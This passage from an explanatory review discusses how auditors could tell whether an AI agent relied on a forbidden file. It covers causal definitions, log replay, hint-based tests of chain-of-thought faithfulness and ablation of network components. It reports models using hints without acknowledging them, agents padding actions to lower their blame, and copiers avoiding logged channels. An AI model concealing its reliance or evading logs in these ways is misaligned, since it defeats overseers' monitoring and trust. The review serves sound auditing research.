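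Sampling can also miss an actual cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* proves that, under certain conditions, a suspect's true score is above zero exactly when it is an actual cause. But the estimated score can be zero if the witnesses that would reveal the cause are rare. If one sample in 1,000 would show that the file mattered, 500 samples all miss it with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. It takes about 3,000 samples to bring this down to 5%. In the paper's test, the method only had to choose which of two rivals was responsible for each bottle, so guessing would have been right half the time. Its accuracy stayed above 85% up to 73–89 variables, depending on the settings. Holding witnesses fixed raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 94.1% with the same number of samples.

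All these methods also start from a finished model. Ibrahim and Pretschner's largest models were generated trees, some joined to random networks, and descriptions of how company insiders could steal an encryption key. An agent's log only lists events, so someone has to supply the equations. Each step of an agent built on a language model may depend on everything already in its context. If so, the number of direct causes and the length of the longest path both grow with the log, and Lee and Bareinboim's guarantee helps little. In the enzyme dispute, ten logged steps from each of the 950 agents would make 9,500 events, more than the largest model Ibrahim and Pretschner tested. An auditor could group the steps into fewer variables, but the verdict might then depend on the grouping.

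### Replaying the steps that mattered

If the auditor has the programs themselves, there may be no need to write equations. Datta, Garg and colleagues, in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, define causes for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. They were interested in security violations, such as an intruder getting into someone's account. A log records each program's steps, and which step sent each message and which step received it. The definition, from 2015, has two phases:

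1. **Find a sufficient part of the log.** Take the opening steps of each program, up to some point. Consider every run that starts from the same state and includes those steps, with the same messages between them. If the violation occurs in all of these runs, and no shorter selection would do, the selection is a "Lamport cause", named after the computer scientist Leslie Lamport.
2. **Remove steps that only let a program proceed.** Keep some of the steps and replace the rest with dummies that have no effect. If a later step needs a value from a dummy, supply an arbitrary one. If the violation still occurs in every run that includes the kept steps, whatever the arbitrary values are, and no smaller selection would do, the kept steps are an actual cause.

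Suppose a program must never send the number 1, but it sets x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 and then sends x. The first phase keeps all four steps, because the program had to pass through them to reach the violation. The second phase keeps only "x = 1" and "send x".

In the main example, a user wants to log in to a server and must first check that the server's encryption key is genuine. The user asks three notaries and accepts the key if at least two confirm it. An adversary intercepts the request and sends its own key, and all three notaries falsely confirm that the key belongs to the server. The user encrypts the password with that key, so the adversary can read the password and log in. Meanwhile, a second user exchanges messages with the server and then with a third user.

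The first phase removes the exchange between the second and third users. It keeps the second user's exchange with the server, because the server had to finish that exchange before it let the adversary in. The second phase removes this exchange too, along with one notary. Any two notaries were enough, so the method finds three independent causes, each containing the adversary, the first user, the server and a different pair of notaries. Each notary therefore counts as part of a cause, even though the other two would have been enough without it.

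We can apply this to a forbidden file by treating "the agent delivered a correct answer" as the violation. If the agent calculates an answer, reads the file and delivers the file's answer, the second phase removes the calculation and keeps the reading. If it delivers its own answer, the second phase removes the reading. An agent that has to open the file to get past some step but ignores its contents also counts as not having relied on it. These results make sense for a ban on copying. However, the programs in the paper can't choose between branches, so they can't represent an agent that would have calculated if the file had been blank. Datta and colleagues say that the definition would extend to other kinds of programs with changes to some of its parts.

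### Clearing an agent with a log

Datta and colleagues suggest that the definition could help with exoneration, meaning reliably identifying agents who should not be blamed, but they leave this to future work. They also observe that if a step appears in no Lamport cause, no information flowed from that step to the occurrence of the violation. The third user therefore gets a strong certificate. The second user gets a weaker one, because its messages to the server are in the Lamport cause but in none of the actual causes. The server had to wait for those messages, but their content made no difference.

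To clear an agent on these grounds, we have to check every independent cause. An auditor who stopped after finding the cause containing the first two notaries would wrongly clear the third. Datta and colleagues prove that every violation in a broad class has at least one cause, but it may have many. If an agent accepts any answer that at least 11 of its 20 sources support, and all 20 agree, then any of 167,960 groups of 11 would have been enough for it to accept the answer.

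Being part of a cause is different from doing something wrong. The first user followed the prescribed program exactly and is in all three causes. The server deviated by answering the second user, but Datta and colleagues call it a "harmless deviant" because it was supposed to take the steps that made it part of the cause. They also mention a film in which a pilot flies drunk, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance crew did not replace a part. The pilot broke a rule without causing the dive, like an agent that reads a forbidden file but delivers its own calculation.

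Datta and colleagues stress that the method needs more than a log. They established the three causes with a written proof about short programs. Nobody could write such a proof for a large language model, so an auditor would have to replace the file's content and rerun the agent a limited number of times. A single failure would show that the remaining steps were not enough to guarantee success, but even a thousand successes would mean only that they probably were, since the next run could still fail.

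### What each agent knew

When several agents work together, one agent's choice often depends on what another has done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study such groups. The long name in the title refers to a standard model in which agents act over a series of steps and each sees only part of the situation. They turn it into a causal model with variables for the state of the world, for each agent's observations and actions, and for its information state, which is whatever it bases its decisions on. The equation for the action of agent i at step t is

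A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U_{i,t})

where I is the information state and U is random noise.

An example shows why information matters. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote, and the victim survives. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, adding the antidote was a cause of survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poisoning fixed and take the antidote away. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee, so this counterfactual scenario (the witness) combines an action with the absence of the information that prompted it.

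Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties that a definition should have to avoid problems like this, and a new definition that has both. One property concerns which actions are eligible to be causes. They tested how often the usual definitions violate it in a version of the card game Goofspiel where the agents can take 12 actions in total. In most games, at least two actions violated the property under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and at least three did under the but-for test. Correcting for both properties changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on how responsibility was calculated.

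This idea needs care when the rule is a ban on copying. The agent that skips its calculation is found to have broken the ban through a witness (W = not R) that is the same kind of combination, so a definition that never allowed such combinations would clear that agent. For a prohibition, it might be better to require consistency between actions and information when judging how *other* agents would have reacted, but not to let an agent use its own unused backup as a defence.

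Triantafyllou and colleagues also want to stop agents from gaming the measure of responsibility. Under their method, an agent can't lower its own degree of responsibility by adding actions that would also have to change for the outcome to change. This should discourage an agent from reading a forbidden file and then running several permitted methods to make the file look less important.

Random choices are harder to deal with. As with Beckers's nondeterministic models, several causal models can fit everything that reruns reveal and still disagree about one occasion. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the file and 50% of the time without it, and today it read the file and succeeded. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent succeeds with the file when U is below 0.9. The model still needs a rule for what the agent does without the file:

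| Without the file, the agent succeeds when | Chance that today's success depended on the file |
|---|---|
| U is below 0.5 | 0.4/0.9 ≈ 44% |
| a new random number is below 0.5 | 50% |
| U is above 0.5 | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 56% |

If an auditor rules against the agent whenever reliance is more likely than not, the choice of causal model determines the verdict. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a family of models that rules out one kind of counterintuitive result, and warn that such choices can strongly affect claims about causes. Unlike a person, an AI system gets its random numbers from actual software, so if the log includes them, an auditor could presumably rerun the software with the same numbers. The result would still depend on an arbitrary feature of how that software turns random numbers into choices.

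### Missing entries

Whether a gap in a log matters depends on how the agent uses its sources. Suppose the log shows that an agent read the file and succeeded, but not whether it did its own calculation. If either reading (R) or calculating (W) was enough for success (Y = R or W), the reading was at least part of a cause in both cases, so the gap doesn't affect a rule that covers parts of causes. But if the agent always prefers its own calculation when it has one, the reading caused the success only if the agent did no calculation. If it did calculate, the reading was not part of a cause.

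An auditor could handle such gaps by considering every way of filling them in, and conclude that the agent did not rely on the file only if reading it is not a cause under any of them. Twenty missing yes-or-no entries allow about a million combinations, but a SAT solver wouldn't have to check them one by one. The auditor could leave the missing values open in the formula and have the solver check whether *any* combination of missing values and witness makes the reading a cause. If none does, the reading was not a cause by itself, however the gaps are filled. To be sure of reliance, the auditor would have to find a witness for every combination that fits the log, which is probably harder to compute.

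This only works for gaps the auditor knows about, not for routes missing from the model. The method based on replaying programs has the same limitation. Datta and colleagues point out that malicious agents' programs may not be available, leaving only evidence of some of their actions, but don't extend the definition to such cases.

Where a complete record is impossible, an auditor can still estimate how much a clean log proves. Suppose 20% of agents in some job copy from the forbidden file, and the log catches 90% of those who do. Among agents with clean logs, the share who copied is

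(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the log catches only half of them, the share rises to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. For the employer described earlier, accepting copied work does nine times as much harm as rerunning the task, so the employer should reject work when the probability of copying is above 10%. This employer could accept the work given the better log but should rerun the task given the worse one, even though neither log contains any sign of copying.

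The calculation assumes that gaps occur by chance. If agents know which channels the log covers, those who want to copy will use the others. The log might then record 90% of ordinary file reads but almost none of the deliberate violations, so a clean log would be very weak evidence that no copying occurred.

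## Testing trained models for reliance

When the records are incomplete, an auditor can sometimes experiment on the agent. If the agent runs on a trained neural network, nobody has written a causal model of it with variables such as "reads the file" and "calculates the answer". McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that we know a network's exact equations, down to the individual parameters, and can intervene on any of them. But the parameters have no obvious meaning. Testers therefore either change the network's input and compare its answers, or change something inside it and measure the effect on the output.

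### Adding a hint to the question

An influential input test comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. They studied two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with and without a hint that pointed to one option. A replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, gives the wording of the six kinds of hint:

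- The user suggests an answer.
- The conversation includes an earlier reply in which the model chose that answer.
- A black square marks the chosen option in ten worked examples, and then marks the hinted option in the question.
- Data attached to the question lists the answer.
- Code from the grading program reveals the answer.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to a system, and states the answer.

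The last of these is the closest to our forbidden file.

Chen and colleagues counted a hint as used if the model chose the hinted option with the hint and a different option without it. They then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, the models acknowledged fewer than 2% of them.

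This rule for deciding that a model used a hint is a but-for test, so it misses reliance on the hint whenever the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. In the Redwood replication's largest run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 2,756 of 2,994 questions correctly without help. On those 2,756, a correct hint matched the answer the model already gave, so the test could not count the hint as used, whether the model worked out the answer again or stopped working as soon as it saw the hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and labels a case "not influenced" if the answer is the same with and without the cue.

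### Correct and incorrect hints

Testers can avoid much of this problem by using hints that point to a wrong answer, which a capable model would rarely choose without the hint. Young did this with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint with more explicit wording. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The switching rate, averaged over the kinds of hint, ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% across models. When a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The acknowledgment rate was lowest for hints that referred to the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for hints that mentioned unauthorised access (79.4%).

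But an auditor who plants a wrong answer in the forbidden file might underestimate how often an agent copies a correct one. All thirty models in the Redwood replication followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones. They were also more likely to acknowledge incorrect hints, by a median of 34 percentage points. An agent that checks the file's answer before using it would reject the planted answer but still rely on a correct one.

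The comparison is less certain than these figures suggest, because the replication could test correct hints only on questions that a model had got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right when asked again without a hint. Suppose a model gets 90 four-option questions wrong and, when asked again without a hint, switches its answer on 30 of them, 24 times to the correct option. Chen and colleagues' correction for chance assumes that such switches spread evenly over the other three options, which would put 10 on the correct one. If the second try had included a correct hint and the model had made the same switches, the correction would wrongly attribute the other 14 to the hint. To check for this, the replication asked each of these questions five times without the hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model got right at least once. The gap in acknowledgment shrank to a median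 of 19 points but remained for all thirty models.

All ten Claude models in the replication followed hints, though the newer ones did so less than the older ones. The replication therefore also disputes the claim in several of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) that recent models had nearly stopped using hints, so the test no longer worked.

It is much easier to establish whether a model's answer changed than whether the model admitted why, because acknowledgment rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the original 39%, and a second method of judging the same responses gave 94.8%. The Redwood replication also failed to reproduce the original figures for this model, and came close to the published acknowledgment rate only when it used an older Claude model as the judge. In Young (2026), *Measuring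 Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, three classifiers gave overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% for the same data, and changing the classifier moved one model from first place to seventh.

### When the reasoning doesn't mention the hint

The hint experiments show that it is unsafe to clear an agent just because its reasoning never mentions the forbidden file. Checking only the final answer would be even less safe. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, while in 0.5% the answer mentioned it but the reasoning did not.

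Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning should not be called unfaithful merely because it leaves out a hint, since any short explanation has to omit something. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts. But more attempts made little difference for the small models when the hint was a black square or attached data. Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Their results from two other tests of the reasoning did not change, however, when they excluded every case that contained words from the hint.

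They also measured two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning the model writes without the hint and c_h the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is measured by changing the question while keeping the reasoning fixed, and the indirect effect by changing the reasoning while keeping the question fixed. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. The hint had changed what the models wrote, which changed their answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model from different points in its reasoning to find out whether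 a hint acts early, late or gradually.

This is similar to holding facts fixed in the Halpern–Pearl definition, but an auditor judging a run in which the agent saw the file would start from what happened in that run. Removing the file while keeping the agent's reasoning would test only the file's direct effect on the answer. If the agent had written the file's answer into its reasoning, it would probably give the same answer again, so the auditor would also have to replace the reasoning.

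Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, block the model's direct route from prompt to answer, so that the answer can draw only on the reasoning. They then measure how much the probabilities of different answers change. A large change suggests a shortcut, although the block removes the question as well as the hint. They tried several measures on two models, one of which acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answers and the other 54.3%. A related measure, which blocks the reasoning instead, ranked the two models in the wrong order. They therefore prefer measures based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text.

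A model's use of a hint is harder to hide when the model has to decode the hint first. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared simple hints with complex ones that had to be decoded, for instance by doing arithmetic. They tested 11 models on questions that each model could usually answer without help. They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the hinted option with no hint, to allow for chance. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points with simple hints, but with complex hints it was near zero for most models and 17 points at most.

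An employer could use this result by storing a forbidden answer in a form that takes work to decode. An agent that used the answer would probably have to write out the decoding. But Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to decode the complex hints or were less inclined to follow them. The models also weren't told to hide anything. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, suggests that reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor models even if it leaves some things out. That would help an auditor catch many violations, but the auditor still couldn't conclude that none occurred just because the reasoning didn't mention any.

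### Removing a part of the network

The other kind of test changes what happens inside the network. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a series of layers and produce a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. Researchers test a component by removing it or replacing its activity, which is called ablation, and measuring how the scores change.

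Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this method on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured its preference as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. Three attention heads, called "name movers", copied the correct name to the output. Yet removing all three reduced the difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads.

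They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues then found similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed an attention layer from the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Another attention layer contributed more, and some layers that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was strongest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' effects changed.

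A small model from their paper shows why removing a component can mislead. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x is a component that normally equals an input u, and f is a backup that is 0 while x works and equals u when x fails. If u = 3, then x = 3, f = 0 and y = 3. Removing x sets it to 0, but f becomes 3 and y stays at 3, so x did not matter by the but-for test. But if we hold f at its actual value of 0 and remove x, y falls to 0.

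McGrath and colleagues distinguish the total effect, measured while the rest of the network is free to respond, from the direct effect, measured with everything else held at its original value. The total effect corresponds to the but-for test, and the direct effect is one of the comparisons that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation may help decide whether the original component or its backup is responsible for an output.

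### Mueller's objection

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that tests of single components will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each have an activity of 1, and a third neuron's activity is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either of the first two leaves the third at 1, so testing them one at a time misses both, just as the but-for test misses two agreeing sources.

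Backup components cause a different problem. Mueller thinks that removing the main component would reveal its role, but that removing its backup would reveal nothing unless the main component was already gone. This seems right if the backup compensates only partly, as it usually did in the Hydra experiments. If it compensates completely, removing either component alone changes nothing, so the researcher misses both.

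A researcher can't avoid the difficulty by following the network one step at a time. In an example that Mueller borrows, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, which depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a forbidden file could change one part of a network, which changes another part, without changing the answer.

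Mueller recommends removing groups of components, switching components on as well as off, and testing more varied inputs. There can be too many groups to test them all. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, which form about 67 million possible groups. They tried random groups, groups of heads with similar roles, and groups selected by an automatic search. Their description of the mechanism appeared complete when they removed the random and role-based groups, but the search found groups whose removal made the described mechanism and the full model differ by up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the original.

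Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Backup heads and the Hydra effect were already clear examples of preemption.

### Finding the backups

More recent methods look for backups deliberately. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start with a known group of main components, S. They remove each other component u twice, once from the intact network and once after removing S, and calculate

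score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S present.

A backup scores highly because it matters only when S is missing. A component scores zero if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally with and without S. Gong and colleagues prove that this second measurement can be essential, because a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement taken from the intact network.

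In a test on the name-moving heads in GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The top of the ranking was far from perfect, with some other heads mixed in with the eight backups. The method also requires someone to identify the main components first.

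Gong and colleagues then removed the main heads and froze the backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. The model's preference for the correct name fell sharply. This method closely resembles holding "Billy's rock hits" at 0 to show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. It also suggests how to test a model that copies an answer from a forbidden file but could have calculated it. A tester would remove the parts that carry the file's answer and freeze the parts that would otherwise calculate one. The tester would first have to find both sets of parts, which is much harder in an agent doing ordinary work than in a small model completing sentences about Mary and John.

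Researchers also disagree about whether the compensating parts are backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like self-repair is a permanent link in the intact model, in which some heads counteract others. On this account, removing a component leaves the opposing heads with less to counteract, so their opposition weakens without any dormant part becoming active. The difference matters for a prohibition, because a head's weaker opposition is not evidence that it could have supplied the answer by itself.

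The results also depend on how a researcher removes a component. Setting its activity to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, so Wang and colleagues used average activity from similar sentences. McGrath and colleagues resampled activity from other prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zeroing and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Zeroing and resampling are different permitted changes, and neither is automatically the right one for a rule about a file.

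Even a careful search can miss a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, removed them, and searched again. The second search found almost nothing, but the paper warns that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different data or a different measure of success.

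### How many runs support "no reliance"

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one run with a hint and one without can't show whether the hint made the difference. Testers therefore run each condition repeatedly and compare how often the model gives the hinted answer, much as in the black-box experiments on advertising. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the hint influenced the model's answers.

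If the rates look the same, the tester needs to say how large an influence the test could have missed. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option in about 20% of runs whether or not the hint is there. With n independent runs in each condition, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rates extends on each side by

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n).

A tester can claim that the hint changes the rate by less than 5 percentage points only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. This takes 492 runs per condition if the two observed rates match exactly. The rates will usually differ a little by chance, so the tester needs more runs to have an 80% probability of passing a model that ignores the hint.

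| Margin | Runs per condition if the observed rates match exactly | Runs per condition for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 123 | 337 |
| 5 points | 492 | 1,345 |
| 1 point | 12,293 | 33,624 |

Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question for a different purpose. Here, that many runs in each condition would leave a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, even if the rates matched. An agent that copied from the file in one run out of twenty could easily go undetected.

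A test needs far fewer runs if the file contains a distinctive planted error that the model would never produce by itself. If the true copying rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no copies in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A tester who ran the model 299 times and never saw the error could say with 95% confidence that the model copies it less than 1% of the time. If the model recognises and rejects errors, this result is weaker evidence about how often it copies correct content.

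These calculations apply only to the conditions tested. Hundreds of runs on one question are weak evidence about another, and asking one question with six hints does not give six independent results. An average can also hide opposite effects. If a hint raises the rate from 20% to 30% on half the questions and lowers it from 20% to 10% on the rest, the overall rate stays at 20%. A test that compares only the averages will then tend to pass the model, however many runs it includes.

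More runs will not reveal that an agent copied a correct answer from a file if it could have calculated the answer itself and succeeds equally often with and without the file. To detect the copying, the tester would have to vary the file's content, examine the agent's reasoning, or find the parts of the network that produced the answer.
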